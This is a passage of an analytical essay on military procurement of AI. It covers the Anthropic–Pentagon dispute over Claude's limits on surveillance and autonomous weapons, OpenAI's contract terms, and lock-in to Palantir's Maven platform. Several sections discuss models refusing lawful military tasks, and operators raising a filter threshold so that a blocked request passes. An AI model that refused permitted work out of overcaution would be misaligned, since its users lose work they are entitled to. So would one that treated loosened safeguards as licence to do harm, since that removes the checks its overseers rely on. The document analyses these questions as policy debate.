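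A more serious but disputed allegation is that Musk ordered a cut in Starlink coverage in late September 2022, including in parts of the Kherson region. Reuters reported the order in *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory from Russia* (2025), citing three people familiar with it. At least 100 terminals reportedly went dark, and Ukrainian troops lost contact with one another during a counteroffensive. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate, and Musk had said earlier that he would never turn off Ukraine's service.

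In another interruption, about 1,300 of the Ukrainian military's Starlink terminals went offline in October 2022 because of a funding problem, CNN reported the following month. An army that worries only about a supplier's politics could miss this more ordinary risk. The Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink service in Ukraine in 2023, but SpaceX still controlled the satellites.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

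Microsoft's withdrawal of services from an Israeli military unit is less disputed, because the company announced it. In August 2025 the Guardian reported, with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence unit, had stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls in Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Its review had found evidence supporting parts of a Guardian report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith said Microsoft did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

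Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's stored data. It relied on its own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages. A cloud firm that cannot read a military's files may still learn enough from bills and news reports to stop the service. In Feaver's terms, the journalists acted as a fire alarm, but they alerted a supplier to its customer's behaviour rather than a government to its supplier's.

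The cut-off was limited, since Microsoft kept other contracts with the Israeli military and said the decision did not affect its cybersecurity work in the region. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon's cloud. If so, the seven weeks between the article and Microsoft's announcement gave the unit time to protect itself. A military that loses access to a closed model cannot move the model to another firm's computers as it can stored recordings.

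## Supplier limits on military use

Microsoft enforced its rules by withdrawing services from Unit 8200. An AI developer can be more selective by training a model to refuse some tasks and carry out others. In its September 2026 opinion, the D.C. Circuit distinguished three kinds of restriction on Claude, including those that Anthropic builds into the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also described three layers of protection: training, automatic safeguards and a usage policy. When the supplier and the military disagree about a request, the layer involved largely determines whose view prevails.

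### Training, filters and written rules

Anthropic has trained Claude never to help with certain tasks, such as making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. For most other requests, it relies on general principles. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) explains that Anthropic's employees write a constitution describing the values the model should have, then train the model on it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave "balancing helpfulness against harm avoidance" as an example of one of these general principles.

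Suppose an officer asks for a plan to jam the mobile phones around an enemy barracks, and a hospital uses the same network. No rule about weapons of mass destruction applies, but a principle about avoiding harm might, and the model's answer could depend on how the officer words the request. Anthropic made the relevant choices when it trained the model, perhaps months earlier, and nobody there makes the decision on the day. The company has not published the technical details of its current constitutional training. Even a customer who had read the whole constitution would have trouble predicting the answer.

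A filter is easier to adjust because the model doesn't need retraining. If the filter gives the jamming request a risk score of 0.7 and blocks everything above 0.6, the operator can let the request through by raising the threshold to 0.8. Whoever sets the filter makes that decision, and this may be the developer, an integrator or the government. Claude Gov's safeguard can only record scores, not block requests, so it did not restrict the Pentagon's use of Claude.

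A usage policy works only if people enforce it, because the policy itself does not stop the model from answering a prohibited request. The supplier must discover a breach before it can complain, sue or stop supplying new versions, which is difficult if it cannot see the prompts. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

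It can also be unclear who made which promise. The integrators whose platforms carried Claude had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work. Tillipman points out that when the military gets a model through an integrator, the developer's own agreement with the government may not fully determine how the military uses it, because the developer and the integrator have a separate agreement with its own terms. If an officer broke the policy on such a platform, Anthropic might have to complain to the integrator, which neither chose the task nor commands the officer.

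| Limit | What happens to a disputed request | Whose choice takes effect first | How the military could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model answers or refuses | The developer's, made before delivery | Get a retrained version, or fine-tune the weights if it has them |
| Filter | The filter blocks the request or lets it through | That of whoever sets the filter | Have the operator adjust the filter |
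| Usage policy | The model can still answer | The military user's | Negotiate different terms |

### The negotiation over Claude

The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out mainly over the usage policy, even though the model's training was the stronger technical constraint. The policy already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare when the Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025. Anthropic told the appeals court that, to its knowledge, the Pentagon had not objected. It says the Pentagon's position changed in September 2025, when the two sides began negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon now wanted permission for "all lawful uses".

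Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, which were narrower than they might sound. The D.C. Circuit's opinion describes an autonomous use in which Claude "independently identifies and classifies an object as a military target", determines that the conditions for an attack are satisfied, and launches the weapon. This description does not cover a model that proposes targets to an officer, as Claude reportedly did in the Iran campaign in early 2026 through Palantir's Maven Smart System.

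Hegseth turned the negotiators' demand into general policy in his AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026. He gave the Pentagon 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told it to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". His stated reason was that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model follows human values and intentions. Because the memo covered every supplier, Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, probably had less room to make an exception for one of them.

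Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from early December until early March. On 15 January Amodei explained his proposed limits in detail, writing that they came from Anthropic's understanding of "how these particular models behave" and that the company was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He also published a long essay that month calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, while Hegseth said publicly that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

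The two men met on 24 February. According to an undisputed account by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would exclude it as a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry, to make it provide Claude without the limits.

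Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree and that current technology could not support some uses safely and reliably. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Hegseth announced the exclusion just over an hour later.

The negotiation continued for a few more days. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received the formal notice of its exclusion later that day. The two sides seem to have been closer on wording than their public statements implied.

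### The reasons each side gave

Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare because it thought Claude would make too many mistakes without a person checking its work. Suppose a model examines 2,000 civilian vehicles and wrongly labels 10 of them (0.5 per cent) as military targets. An officer who checks every label might catch eight of the mistakes, while a fully autonomous system could attack all 10 vehicles. The objection is partly a factual claim that the Pentagon could test, and it should weaken as models improve. But somebody has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable, and the Pentagon can reasonably say that this is a military judgement for which it is legally responsible.

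The company objected to domestic surveillance mostly on legal grounds. Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records from a commercial broker and combine them with property records and social media posts. A model could build profiles of millions of people this way, compared with a few hundred for a team of analysts. Each step might be legal even though Congress had never considered the result. Amodei also warned that Claude could collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

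Better models will not remove the objection to surveillance and may strengthen it. The objection is also more open to the charge that a company is making public policy, because Anthropic was asking the government to accept a limit that was not in the law. Anthropic did not present its position as purely technical, saying that giving up its essential limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

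In a memo of 2 March explaining the Pentagon's side, Michael wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". Hegseth likewise demanded access for "every LAWFUL purpose". On this view, elected officials have already decided what the armed forces may do, and a supplier should not add prohibitions of its own. Another argument is practical. If four suppliers have four different policies, a planner who switches models during an operation has to check whether the task is still allowed.

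The Pentagon could object to the limits even if it planned neither use, because people can disagree about what a limit covers. For example, a warship may have only seconds to shoot down incoming drones, so its defences may need to fire without waiting for an officer. If a model helped run those defences, people could disagree about whether that was lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's terms would have given the company a say in deciding, while an "any lawful use" clause leaves the decision to the Pentagon.

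Michael counted an Anthropic executive's question about one use as evidence of hostility, even though he wrote that the contractor's terms "clearly permitted" that use. This shows how little the Pentagon wanted to discuss operations with a supplier.

Amodei also told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which the limits had obstructed a military operation. If he was right, the Pentagon had lost little by accepting them so far. It could still reasonably worry about later operations, especially since it planned to use Claude much more widely.

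### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI negotiated its agreement with the Pentagon in a few days and has published only parts of it. The agreement permits "all lawful purposes", and in practice the Pentagon's own lawyers are the first to decide what is lawful. A court might later disagree, but to challenge a use, OpenAI would have to learn about it and then find a way to bring a dispute about classified work before a judge.

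The published terms deal with the most controversial uses by referring to existing rules on autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance, intelligence oversight and military involvement in law enforcement. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the result was "no use of OpenAI technology for mass domestic surveillance" and no use to direct autonomous weapons. Anthropic wanted similar-sounding bans, but ones that would apply whatever the law allowed. A ban that depends on existing rules adds little to them. It mainly gives OpenAI a contractual reason to complain if the Pentagon breaks a rule it already has to follow.

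OpenAI says the contract refers to these laws and policies "as they exist today". If the Pentagon relaxed its policy on autonomous weapons in 2027, and the contract preserves the 2026 policy, a new use could be lawful and still break the contract. OpenAI would then have a limit stricter than the law, which is what Hegseth refused to give Anthropic. The Pentagon would presumably reply that "all lawful purposes" means whatever is lawful at the time. Tillipman notes that nobody can assess how the provision works without the full agreement.

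On 2 March, after public criticism, Altman announced an amendment that, "consistent with applicable laws", bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals. Tillipman thinks both qualifications matter. The first could mean that the ban covers only surveillance that is already illegal, and the Pentagon would interpret the law itself.

The word "intentionally" also makes it unclear what the ban on domestic surveillance covers. An analyst might ask the model to map a foreign arms dealer's contacts and get a list of 300 people, 40 of them American. The search is probably allowed because the analyst did not set out to watch Americans. If the analyst then asks for the daily movements of those 40 people, it is much harder to call the surveillance accidental. It is unclear whether the ban applies if the system adds their movements to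 the original answer without being asked. Tillipman warns that the qualification could defeat the ban unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable results or requires special handling for them.

Some qualification is probably unavoidable, because searches for foreign intelligence will often turn up information about Americans, and a ban on every such result would make the model useless for much of the work. But the word "intentionally" makes the limit depend on an analyst's purpose, which a supplier can rarely observe.

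OpenAI also says the Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This limit is easier to check, because each account belongs to a particular organisation. But it would not cover everyone who does intelligence work, since ordinary military commands also have intelligence staff.

### When a filter blocks a lawful order

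The safety stack is the only part of OpenAI's agreement that could stop a task as it happens, and the company says it has full discretion over the stack. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei reportedly called the arrangement "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since he ran a competitor that had just lost its Pentagon work.

If a classifier blocks an officer's lawful order, OpenAI's choice takes effect before anyone can consult the contract. The officer can rephrase the request, use another model or do the work by hand. OpenAI's security-cleared staff may also be able to loosen the filter, if they are available.

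A formal dispute would come later, and its outcome would depend on the type of agreement. Under an ordinary federal contract, a contractor usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek money afterwards. The government can also order changes or end the contract for its own convenience. These rules would favour the Pentagon, but OpenAI's February terms amended a 2025 other transaction agreement, so they probably apply only if the parties wrote them in. A clause stating which provision has priority would settle the matter, but neither side has published one.

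Hegseth's January memo is the best evidence of how the Pentagon would argue. Tillipman reads Hegseth's demand for models free from usage policy constraints as covering filters and trained refusals as well as written terms. The wording also allows a narrower reading, because a filter is not itself a usage policy. Tillipman is probably right about what the Pentagon wants, though, since the distinction would matter little to a commander who needed an answer.

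In most cases, the Pentagon would probably complain and OpenAI would adjust the filter. Anthropic dealt with refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in much the same way. This is a reasonable way to fix a problem that comes up every week, but it is too slow when an order matters for only twenty minutes.

When a filter misses a prohibited request, the Pentagon gets its answer at once, and OpenAI has to object afterwards, if it notices. OpenAI could end the agreement, but that would also withdraw the model from every permitted use. So even a supplier that runs its own filters has far more influence over requests its filters detect than over those they miss.

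### Pressure to reduce refusals

Pentagon officials also seem to have asked OpenAI for a model that would refuse less often. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that a list of what the company would deliver uses the phrase "minimal refusal rates" to define "OpenAI Mission Models", a version for national security work. OpenAI says the passage comes from an earlier draft and that it rejected the language. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase is in no active contract with the company.

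A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not the final text. OpenAI and the government had also signed a separate paper on 6 February agreeing to a contract version with the same number. The agreement of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted everything under it. OpenAI's denial is specific and the Pentagon now supports it, so the phrase is probably not in the signed contract. The draft is still good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted.

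A low refusal rate would be a poor target because it does not show which requests a model refuses. Suppose users make 10,000 requests and the contract prohibits 50 of them. One model refuses 40 of the prohibited requests and 10 lawful ones. Another refuses 5 of the prohibited requests and 45 lawful ones. Both have a refusal rate of 0.5 per cent, but the first is better for both the military and the supplier.

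The General Services Administration has proposed a similar rule for civilian agencies. According to Tillipman, its draft clause would require suppliers to allow any lawful government purpose. It would also prohibit AI systems from refusing to produce data or analysis because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". The second requirement goes further than a promise about permitted uses because it applies to how the software behaves. A developer that had trained refusals into a model for all its customers might have to make a different version for the government.

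It would also have to work out which policies are discretionary. A company that blocked work on tax enforcement because it disliked taxes would clearly be using its discretion. But refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent is also discretionary unless a law requires the refusal, and a public health laboratory might have a good reason to ask. The clause would give the laboratory a way to insist on an answer, but it might also lead a supplier to remove a safeguard that the agency would rather keep.

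The clause could affect surveillance of Americans more than the military contracts do, because civilian departments, including Homeland Security, do much more law enforcement inside the United States than the armed forces do.

### Does a private refusal displace elected authority?

Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Thayer makes a calmer version of this argument in a brief supporting the government, writing that only officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how the country fights its wars. Voters can replace a president who fights a war badly, but not Amodei or Altman.

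Anthropic replied that it had never challenged the Pentagon's right to choose its contractors. It did not try to stop the Pentagon from buying an autonomous weapon or a surveillance system from another supplier. A veto would have prevented the government from acting at all. Hegseth's own remarks support the company on this point, since Anthropic's refusal could not have done that if he really had many other vendors.

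That reply is weaker if the alternatives are much worse. According to Anthropic's own brief, Pentagon officials called Claude "far and away the best" model, so losing it might have delayed some work or made it less accurate. If one firm in four refuses, the Pentagon can use the other three. But the reply would fail almost entirely if every leading developer adopted the same limit, because a few company boards would then have decided that the armed forces must do without the best models for that task, at least until the government could build its own or adapt an open-weight one.

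The argument about elected authority is more convincing for trained refusals than for the two limits Anthropic defended. Officials could read those limits before deciding whether to sign, but they cannot know in advance everything a model will refuse, so they may discover a restriction only when the model refuses a lawful task. According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeals court's ruling, made a related distinction between deceptive interference and a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions.

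Other supporters of Anthropic appeal to the seller's rights. FIRE (2026), a free-speech organisation, and its co-signatories argued that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's design choices, including Claude's safeguards. Anthropic also says it has never offered any customer a model without a usage policy, so it was asking the Pentagon to accept the same basic condition as the others. If a company may choose what to make and on what terms to sell it, it can surely decline a contract.

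The military may already depend on a product by the time a supplier declines. A truck manufacturer that dislikes a war can refuse the next order, but it cannot stop the army from driving the trucks it already has. A software supplier may have much more power after the sale. The right to decline is therefore easiest to defend before the military has built its work around a product, or when the supplier gives it time to change. Anthropic's case was fairly strong by this standard, because it had stated its two limits from the start and the Pentagon was asking for new terms. A supplier that added restrictions in the middle of an operation would have a much weaker claim.

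In his January essay, Amodei makes the more ambitious argument that democracies need a "hard line" against their own abuse of AI. Surveillance of a whole population used to require thousands of officials, some of whom might have refused to take part or told the press. An executive who can do the same work with a model needs far fewer people to cooperate. If the model's developer refuses, it restores some of the check those officials provided. This argument is strongest when a president acts without Congress, because the company is then resisting one elected branch rather than the whole government.

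But private refusal is an unreliable check. Another company's directors might use the same power to block something the public badly needs. A president can also look for a more willing supplier. The Pentagon reached agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI to use their models on classified networks, so it had access to advanced AI despite Anthropic's refusal.

Anthropic's refusal may have had more effect as a warning. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting its position, and a user boycott of OpenAI helped Claude reach first place in Apple's App Store. OpenAI added its surveillance amendment within three days of announcing its deal, and Tillipman attributes the change to this public reaction. Anthropic could not dictate the Pentagon's terms, but it made them a public issue. The final decision stayed with the government, which would not have been the case with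 a block inside the software.

### What Congress has settled

Tillipman thinks Congress and the courts should answer these questions, because contracts were never designed to govern surveillance or autonomous weapons. A contract binds only its signatories, who can change it without a public debate, whereas a statute can apply to every supplier and agency and lasts across administrations unless Congress changes it. A statute would also make the argument about elected authority much clearer. If Congress had explicitly approved a use, a company could no longer say it was resisting an executive acting alone. If Congress had prohibited the use, an "any lawful use" clause would exclude it without special wording from the supplier.

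Congress may take years to legislate limits, while the military gets new models every few months. Lawmakers may also write rules that suit today's systems but make little sense for later ones. The executive would still interpret the statute first, often in secret, so a law on surveillance would need some way for judges or congressional committees to find out how agencies were applying it. These problems are serious, but contracts have most of them too. For example, OpenAI's published surveillance terms rely largely on laws that Congress passed decades before modern language models existed.

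The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the main surveillance statute that OpenAI's amendment cites, generally requires a court order before the government can wiretap someone inside the United States to gather foreign intelligence. Congress wrote it mainly to control the interception of communications. It does not generally stop an agency from buying personal records and using a model to combine them, which is close to the problem Anthropic described. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 restricts the use of the armed forces to enforce domestic law, but it has exceptions and is not a general privacy law.

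Congress has left most of the policy on autonomous weapons to the Pentagon. The department's 2023 directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and requires senior officials to review certain weapons, but it does not ban fully autonomous ones. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to the directive, and the act for fiscal 2025 requires the department to report regularly on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Neither requirement gives Congress a vote before the Pentagon relaxes its policy.

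## Command platforms and the cost of changing supplier

The Pentagon removed Claude in just over seven months, but it kept the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform through which many officers had used Claude. During those months it was making the platform a permanent programme. Armed forces can usually replace a language model more easily than the platform around it. A model takes in text and returns text, so another developer's model can accept the same prompt. The platform contains years of work by the military and the supplier, little of which would run on a competitor's product.

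### What a platform holds

Much of this work involves matching data from different sources. One database might list a vehicle as "TRK", another might use the manufacturer's code, and a satellite image might show only its outline. Before an officer can search for trucks, engineers have to write mappings that link these records to the same kind of object. If a headquarters connects 40 databases with 150 fields each, they have to map and check 6,000 fields. The government would lose these mappings if it changed supplier, because they are part of the supplier's software.

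The platform also controls what each user can see. For example, a liaison officer from an allied country might be allowed to see a ship's position but not the source that reported it. A new supplier would have to reproduce thousands of these permissions, and a mistake could expose a secret or hide a warning from someone who needs it.

Staff build workflows on the platform, such as a sequence that sends a possible target to an analyst, then a lawyer, then the officer who decides. Integrations connect the platform to radios, weapons and other firms' software, so those firms may have to help with any change. Security officials approve a particular combination of software, so a new platform needs a new approval. People who use it in an emergency also need enough practice to work quickly without looking up instructions.

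### From Google to Palantir

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 so that software could find people and objects in surveillance video. Cameron Stanley, who once led the project and is now the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said analysts who watched screens all day got tired and missed things. Google was the main industry partner until 2018, when it withdrew after thousands of its employees protested. Toh and Mullins recount that Palantir quickly took over the contract. The change may have been fairly easy because the project was only a year old and few commanders depended on it yet.

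Besides searching video, the Maven Smart System now puts many data feeds on a shared map, tracks targets and recommends weapons. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Stanley turned an object on the map into a "detection" with a few clicks. He then moved it into a workflow, compared proposed courses of action and chose how to strike it. Officers had previously needed eight or nine systems for this work.

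Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Assuming 40-hour weeks, this would cut 4,000 hours of work to four. Sankar has a commercial interest in the claim, and his figures may leave out the time people need to check the plan. But even a far smaller saving would make a commander reluctant to give up the platform.

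Palantir still owns the Maven software. Stanley called it "Palantir's software-as-a-service product", which means the military pays for continued access. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with a ceiling of $480 million, initially for five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. A year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Officials expected many more users, so the increase is not evidence that Palantir exploited the military's dependence. By March 2026 every combatant command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

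### A permanent programme

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September. This status gives a programme its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Feinberg's memo contained almost two dozen instructions for the change, and the Pentagon does not seem to have announced whether it completed them all on time.

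Virginia Burger, an analyst at POGO, said in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) that Maven was now "in as permanent a position as a program can get". CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors, weapons and commanders across the armed services. A former senior defence official warned that if Palantir made Maven the main platform for that plan, it "would lock them in for a decade".

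Feinberg argued that stable funding would let the Pentagon test Maven properly and make it clear who was accountable for it. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also saw a benefit, because the new status requires the armed services to organise training and maintenance. But she thought Maven had grown so successfully because it had very little structure, and she worried that the change might stifle innovation.

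In principle, permanent funding is for Maven rather than Palantir, so Congress could keep paying for the programme while the Pentagon hired another firm to run it. But the programme consists largely of Palantir's own software, so replacing Palantir would mean replacing most of what the Pentagon's officers use.

Feinberg also moved all Maven contracts to the Army's enterprise agreement with Palantir. The Army signed that agreement in summer 2025 to combine 75 contracts into one, with a ceiling of $10 billion over up to ten years. The Army gets volume discounts, and a single negotiator buying for everyone should get a better price than dozens of offices buying separately.

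The agreement also makes it easier to buy another Palantir product than a competitor's. An office can order the Palantir product under terms the Army has already negotiated, but it may have to begin a new purchase to get the competitor's, even if that one is cheaper.

### The Army's "black box" memo

The Army is building another platform, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. In July 2025 it awarded a $100 million prototype agreement to a team led by Anduril, which makes drones and military software. The team included Palantir and Microsoft. Anduril said it had a prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after that.

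On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". He was concerned that an enemy could get into the system and stay undetected. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) quotes the main complaint: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". Chiulli added that the Army could not verify that the software was secure. He called the result a "black box", according to Pomerleau, in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

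Chiulli found that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of security clearance, and that the system kept no log of what users did. It also ran other firms' applications that had not gone through an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities awaiting assessment.

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the problems. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Even if that is true, a commander's secrets could still have leaked through another part of the system. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process for finding and reducing such risks. He said the team had fixed most of the problems within days or weeks, but one application still needed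 work, according to Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*.

By the following summer the Army had described more regular checks. Joe Welch, who oversees the programme, said every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that Army Cyber Command had spent a year testing the platform's defences and passing its findings to the developers. These accounts come from the organisations that built or bought the system, so they are weaker evidence than an outside test. Still, Chiulli's memo shows that Army officials could inspect the prototype well enough to find serious faults, and the suppliers seem to have acted on his findings.

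The speed of the fixes suggests that some of the faults were missing controls rather than deep design flaws. Adding controls to a prototype is much cheaper than adding them to a platform the whole Army uses. If Chiulli had found the same problems three years later, the Army might have had to keep using an insecure system while waiting for the suppliers to fix it.

Feinberg's memo may make a similar warning about Maven less likely. It moved responsibility for Maven's security approvals from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, to the Pentagon's research and engineering directorate. Feinberg also told that directorate to help run the transition. Giving one office both jobs could speed up approvals, but officials who must meet a deadline may be slower to report a fault that would delay the transition.

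The Army did try to keep two NGC2 suppliers. In September 2025 it gave Lockheed Martin's team a separate award, and the two teams tested their versions with different divisions. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril's Lattice software as the common data layer, which carries data, applications and AI models between systems. Lockheed now helps to install Lattice. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the choice of Lattice is part of a ten-year contract with Anduril worth up to $20 billion.

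The Army had a good reason to choose one data layer, because two incompatible ones would have made it harder for units to share information. But the choice ended competition for the part of the system that will probably be hardest to replace. Lockheed's engineers will still know how the system works, which might help the Army find a second supplier later, but Lockheed will no longer have its own product in use.

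### The arithmetic of changing supplier

A buyer that cares only about value for money should change platforms when the gain is greater than the cost of moving. Let *G* be the total gain from the new platform over the years the buyer expects to use it. Let *D* be the cost of moving the data, *I* the cost of rebuilding integrations and workflows, *A* the cost of new security approvals, *T* the cost of retraining staff, and *P* the cost of running both systems until the new one is ready. The buyer moves if

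*G > D + I + A + T + P*

The figures below are illustrative. They compare changing a whole platform with changing only the language model inside it.

| Cost in $ million | New model, same platform | New platform |
|---|---|---|
| Moving data (*D*) | 0 | 40 |
| Rebuilding integrations and workflows (*I*) | 8 | 60 |
| Security approvals (*A*) | 5 | 20 |
| Retraining (*T*) | 3 | 30 |
| Running both systems (*P*) | 4 | 50 |
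| Total | 20 | 200 |

Suppose the current platform costs $100 million a year and a competitor offers one that is just as good for $80 million. Over five years the buyer would save $100 million, but moving would cost $200 million, so it stays. The current supplier could even raise its price. Call the competitor's yearly price *r*, the total cost of moving *S* and the number of years *n*. The highest price the supplier can charge without losing the buyer is

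*r + S/n*

The platform owner can charge up to $120 million a year, which is its competitor's price of $80 million plus $40 million a year for the $200 million cost of moving, spread over five years. That is 50 per cent more than the competitor charges. If a competing model costs $20 million a year, the same formula gives the current model's developer a limit of $24 million, only 20 per cent more.

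If the new platform also did work worth an extra $30 million a year, the total gain would be $250 million and the buyer should move. But the cost comes first and the gain arrives over several years. An official who expects to leave in two years would see most of the disruption and only $100 million of the gain, and so may put off the decision even when moving would be good for the military.

The cost of changing supplier can also grow each year. The $60 million for integrations and workflows might cover 600 workflows at $100,000 each. If staff build another 100, changing supplier will cost $10 million more, even though no official decided to make the military more dependent on its supplier.

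A supplier that expects to earn an extra $200 million later may offer a low price to win the first contract, so the buyer might pay no more in total than it would have without lock-in. A long fixed-price contract also limits price increases until renewal. The Army may therefore benefit from Palantir's discounts even if the company offers them partly to make itself harder to replace.

The formula leaves out what happens if the move goes wrong. A headquarters that loses its map of enemy forces during an attack may not be able to catch up later, as a company can after a day without its accounting software. A commander might refuse to change platforms in wartime at any price. Besides charging more, the supplier could use its position to, for example, take longer to repair faults or refuse to connect a competitor's product. A government may find this kind of hold-up harder to notice than a higher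 bill.

### Removing Claude

The order to remove Claude tested whether the model could be changed while the platform stayed. Anthropic's products had to be removed within 180 days, by around the end of August. Hegseth ordered the change because of a dispute over use limits, not because he expected a better product, so it was not the kind of choice the formula describes. Before the order, an official had acknowledged that competing models were "just behind" for specialised government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

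Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir as saying it was "simple to swap out the models." Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, expected the approvals and the work around the model to take much longer than the swap itself. She said that even installing Microsoft Office on Pentagon computers could take months.

In mid-March, Stanley said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products that US forces were using in Iran. Reuters then interviewed staff and contractors and reported that Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software (Air Force Times, 2026). Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff had gone back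 to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel.

Some people were also delaying on purpose. Staff kept using Claude to build new workflows, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly in the hope of a settlement. The court order that suspended part of the exclusion may have given them another reason to wait. The length of the transition is therefore a poor measure of its technical difficulty.

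The Pentagon began testing replacements for Claude in early March. It asked 25 "power users" to compare models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, Reuters, 2026) reports that generals also called smaller defence AI firms.

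The Pentagon missed its August target. On 10 September Michael, the under secretary, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the Pentagon's reliance on a single model was a mistake, whatever had happened with Anthropic. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of a BBC report. Six days later, Sankar said on television that the change had had no operational impact.

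The whole removal took about 220 days, well under the 12 months at the low end of Saunders's estimate. This may be mainly because the Pentagon kept Maven. Its data mappings and permissions could stay in place, and Palantir could fit new models into a platform that officials had already approved. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir seems to have published what the work cost or who paid for it.

It is harder to judge whether the replacements are as good. Toh and Mullins had doubts in October, but much of the reporting they cite on the Pentagon's difficulties dates from March. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster. In March a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both accounts could be right, since the developers had several months to improve their models.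 Maven's users may also have been comparing new versions of ChatGPT with an old version of Claude.

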